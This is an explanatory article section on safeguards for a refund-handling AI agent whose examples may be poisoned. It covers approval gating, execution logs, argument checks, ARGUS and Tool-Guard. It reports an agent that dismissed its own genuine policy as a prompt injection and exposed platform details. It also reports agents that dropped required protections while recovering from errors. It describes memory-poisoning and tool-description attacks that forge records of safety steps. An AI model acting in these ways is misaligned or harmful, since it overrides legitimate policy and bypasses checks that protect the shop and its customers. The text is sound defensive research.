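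Ranking doubtful memories lower seems a poor substitute. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a search that did this and found it statistically indistinguishable from no defence.

None of these safeguards examines the calls inside an example, so they work equally well for all five kinds of change in the refund table. But each covers only examples that arrive in certain ways. Version control covers examples that people write or install, separate stores cover other users' runs, and signatures cover records that bypass the normal way of saving.

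### Narrow permissions

Permissions limit which tools an agent can use, on which records and up to what amount. Agent frameworks differ partly in their permissions, and the same poisoned skills ran far more often in OpenHands than in the more restrictive Claude Code. The refund shop could cap each payment at 100 euros, allow payments only to the card that paid for the order, and give the agent no tool that sends data outside the company.

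*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a support agent authorized to refund up to $500. When a customer asked for a larger refund, the agent looked up the account, checked what the customer was entitled to and opened a ticket for someone more senior. It never called `process_refund`. But in three of ten runs with Claude Opus 4.7, the agent took the right actions and then, in its reply, exposed details of the platform and dismissed its own policy as a prompt injection. Training a model to distrust suspicious instructions can evidently make it distrust genuine ones.

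A cap limits the loss from each mistake but does not prevent the mistake. The lamp cost 59 euros, so the refund would still go through. A hundred such refunds would cost 5,900 euros, so the shop would also want a limit on the daily total.

### Making the payment depend on the policy check

The refund agent's most important safeguard is a rule inside `issue_refund`. The tool should refuse to run without a valid result from `check_refund`:

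1. When a refund is due, `check_refund` saves an approval in a database that the agent cannot edit. The approval contains the order number, the amount and an expiry time.
2. When the agent calls `issue_refund`, the tool looks for an unused approval for that order that has not expired.
3. If it finds one, it pays the approved amount, even if the agent asked for a different amount, and marks the approval as used.
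4. If it finds none, it pays nothing and returns an error.

An agent that has learned to skip the check, pay first or pay after a timeout will now get an error. An agent that tries to pay a claim for a missing parcel will also get an error, because `check_refund` doesn't approve those claims.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tests a similar idea. The attacker plants notes in an agent's memory falsely recording that a safety step, such as validating a source, has already happened. The defence keeps a separate log of the steps that really ran, which only trusted code can write to. The agent may skip a step only if it is in the log. Without a defence, notes reworded to avoid obvious warning signs succeeded against GPT-4o in 295 of 300 trials. With the log, they never succeeded against any of the three models in 300 trials each, and no agent had to repeat a step that had really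 run. Signatures didn't help, because the attacker wrote the notes through a component that was allowed to sign them.

Rahman and Kim also tried a simpler version that only checked whether the step had ever run. An attacker could defeat it with a forged log entry or a genuine entry for a different record. In the shop, an approval to refund the kettle must not allow a refund for the lamp. The full version also has a weakness: its entries never expire, so the refund approval needs an expiry time. Otherwise an approval given on the 29th day after delivery could still release money on the 60th.

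### Checking arguments outside the model

Code can also check the values in a call. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves what an agent's tools return and checks each proposed change against those records. Its 12 rules for retail include requirements that an order belongs to the customer, a returned item has been delivered, and a refund goes to a payment method on record. The software removes any call that breaks a rule and either tells the agent what to fix or refuses the request.

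All three models in the main comparison completed more retail tasks but fewer telecom tasks. Kimi K2.5's completion rate, for example, rose from 57.5% to 70.6% on retail and fell from 90.8% to 76.5% on telecom. The system also shows the agent a summary of the saved records, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the rules.

No such rule would catch the wrong reason code, because the shop's records don't contain the customer's real reason. The shop could solve this by having customers choose the reason on a form and sending that choice straight to `check_refund`. The agent would no longer write the argument, so a poisoned example couldn't change it. Customers could still commit ordinary fraud by lying on the form.

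Alternatively, a second model could compare the call with the conversation. JevAct, described in *Think Before You Act* (2026), does this before an agent changes any data. Code checks the facts in tool records, and a separate model answers fixed questions about the conversation, such as whether the user asked for the action. On telecom tasks, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for all eight agents. Claude Opus 5.5, which was already strong, rose from 74.6% to 82.5%. On airline tasks, four agents improved and two got worse.

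JevAct is too lenient to be the last check before a payment. It sends a faulty change back at most twice, then lets the next attempt through unchecked. An agent that keeps copying a bad example could therefore get a faulty change through on its third attempt. *PolicyGuide* (2026) is stricter and keeps a tool locked until other tools have confirmed facts that satisfy every condition in the policy.

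### Fixing the fallback in code

The rule in `issue_refund` prevents an unapproved payment but doesn't determine what the agent does next. An agent that has learned a bad fallback might keep retrying, or tell the customer that the money is on its way. The shop can have its own software handle the error instead. When `check_refund` times out, the software could retry twice, a minute apart, then call `queue_for_review` and send the customer a standard message. A poisoned example would then have no effect on how that error is handled.

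The shop would have to do this for each kind of failure it can foresee, and a fixed response may not suit every case. Retrying won't correct a wrong order number, for example. It makes sense to set the response in advance where a mistake costs money and let the agent decide elsewhere.

### ARGUS

Ma and colleagues take a more flexible approach with ARGUS, published in November 2026. In their earlier experiments with failing tools, agents often dropped protections while recovering from errors. ARGUS lets the agent look for another way to finish the task, but every alternative must meet the same requirements.

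The company specifies what must be true before each sensitive action, such as a scan before an upload. ARGUS tracks which requirements the agent has met and ties the evidence to a particular item, so if a file changes after its scan, the scan no longer counts. If the scanner fails, the requirement remains unmet.

After a failure, the agent can propose a recovery plan. ARGUS tests file and upload plans on copies and rejects any that would act without a required protection, such as one that edits a file before backing it up.

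ARGUS checks the requirements again immediately before each sensitive action, because circumstances may have changed since it accepted the plan. It also checks them for tool calls that weren't part of a plan.

Ma and colleagues tested four models on 12 tasks, with protective services that either worked or failed. They compared no enforcement with two forms of enforcement by ARGUS, blocking alone and blocking with guidance towards a safe alternative. Agents lost a protection 97 times in 864 runs, but never in the 576 runs scheduled with enforcement. A correctly built barrier should produce this result, so the test mainly confirms that ARGUS worked as designed on the actions it controlled. ARGUS can't stop an action that bypasses it or enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down.

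Task completion is more informative. When the protective service failed and ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. When ARGUS also gave guidance, the model safely completed 21 of 33. Adding guidance raised DeepSeek Flash from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, while DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly all its tasks with blocking alone. The agents executed only 21 checked recovery plans in the whole experiment, so most of the benefit probably came from the guidance rather than from those plans.

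In a separate set of scripted tests that included payments, ARGUS required a new approval when a fee changed from 20 to 21, even though the new fee was within the permitted limit. Ma and colleagues also withdrew or changed permissions between the plan and the action. A version of ARGUS that rechecked permissions rejected all 112 of these actions, while a version without the recheck rejected none.

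None of these experiments included a poisoned example. ARGUS should still stop a refund agent that has learned to pay after a timeout, because the requirements come from the company and no example can remove them. It would not stop the lamp refund, which has a real approval based on a false reason.

### Tool-Guard

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes Tool-Guard, a defense against attacks in which one tool's poisoned description makes the agent misuse another tool. Before each call runs, a model checks whether the call fits the user's request and whether its arguments come from the request or earlier results. If the call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves the called tool to a separate list. The agent then plans twice, once with the descriptions of the tools on that list and once with all the others. The poisoned description can no longer influence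 the use of the separated tool, but both tools remain available.

In one test with GPT-4o mini, Tool-Guard reduced the attack success rate from 10.3% to zero. Shi and colleagues repeated the test five times with three models, and the table gives the average results with Tool-Guard in place.

| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65.7% | 56.6% | 0.8% |
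| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 54.9% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.8% | 38.2% | 0.4% |

The attacks rarely succeeded, but agents' task completion rates were 9 to 24 percentage points lower under attack. Some of this loss may come from Tool-Guard, since Shi and colleagues found that the attack alone did little to stop agents from finishing their tasks.

Isolated planning would help less if the poison were an example. Tool-Guard separates only tool descriptions, so a demonstration in the system prompt or retrieved from memory would be present both times the agent plans. A bad example in a tool's own description would also stay with that tool. If every sample in `check_refund` gives "damaged" as the reason, moving `check_refund` to a separate list doesn't remove those samples. Isolation could help only when an example in one tool's description affects calls to another tool.

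The checks might still help, because they compare a call with the user's request and so could detect that a customer who dislikes a lamp never called it damaged. But the check on arguments also uses the rest of the context, where several bad runs could make "damaged" look normal. Shi and colleagues tested a version with only the checks, using GPT-4o. It stopped attacks as well as the full system did, but the agent completed 55.7% of ordinary tasks instead of 72.2%. Against a poisoned example, Tool-Guard would probably perform much like this reduced version.

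### Which changes each safeguard covers

The table shows how the safeguards on actions apply to the five ways a demonstration can mislead the refund agent. The entries for ARGUS and Tool-Guard are predictions, because neither has been tested on such demonstrations.

| Safeguard | Wrong tool | Wrong argument | Wrong order | Missing check | Bad response to an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Only forbidden tools | Limits the amount | No | No | Only forbidden tools |
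| Argument checks in code | No | Order and amount, not the reason | No | No | No |
| Approval required by `issue_refund` | Unapproved payments | Amount, not the reason | Yes | Yes | Unapproved payments |
| Fallback fixed in code | No | No | No | No | Yes, for foreseen errors |
| ARGUS | Actions on its list | Approved values, not the reason | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool-Guard | Perhaps | Perhaps, including the reason | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

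Tool-Guard's checks aren't based on the shop's policy, so they would be unlikely to flag a payment that comes too early. The approval rule covers the most cases for the least work. The rule and a form for the reason would together stop the unsafe payment in all five rows of the original table.

### What the safeguards cost

The shop could avoid poisoned examples by using none, but it would lose the gain in accuracy that Anthropic measured for complex arguments. Correcting a bad example may also work better than deleting it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) tested retail tasks in which an agent had retrieved a lesson known to be wrong. Deleting the lesson reduced the repeated error from 50% to 30% of runs and raised task success from 40% to 55%, and correcting it worked better still. If the refund shop finds an example that records an unwanted lamp as damaged, it should consider correcting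 the reason and keeping the example.

Safeguards also block legitimate work. The developers of JevAct built a check for agents that hand a case to staff too early, but switched it off for airline tasks because it wrongly flagged 26% of hand-offs in cases that the agent had otherwise solved. Sharma's random draws lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. In the refund shop, the main burden would fall on staff. If `check_refund` fails 50 times a month and each case takes five minutes to review, they would spend about four hours a month on reviews. An attacker who can overload the check can no longer get money that way, but can still fill the review queue and delay other customers' refunds.

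The delay a safeguard adds depends mostly on whether it calls a model. Looking up a step in Rahman and Kim's log took about 1.5 milliseconds with 1,000 entries, or 0.12% of the time for one model call. Tool-Guard used about 1.4 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent and took 3.7 times as long. On banking tasks, the average time rose from about 4 seconds to 15. A customer waiting for a refund might accept that delay, but the extra tokens would noticeably increase a busy company's bill.

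Finally, someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. LedgerAgent needed only 28 for three fields of business, which suggests that a small shop could manage with a handful. JevAct has a model turn the written policy into questions. It produced 86 for the airline tasks, and the software then dropped 17 because they led to too many objections. Rules go out of date just as examples do. If the shop extends its deadline for returns from 30 to 45 days and nobody updates `check_refund`, the code will refuse every return made between days 31 and 45, and the agent won't be able to help those customers even if its examples are good.
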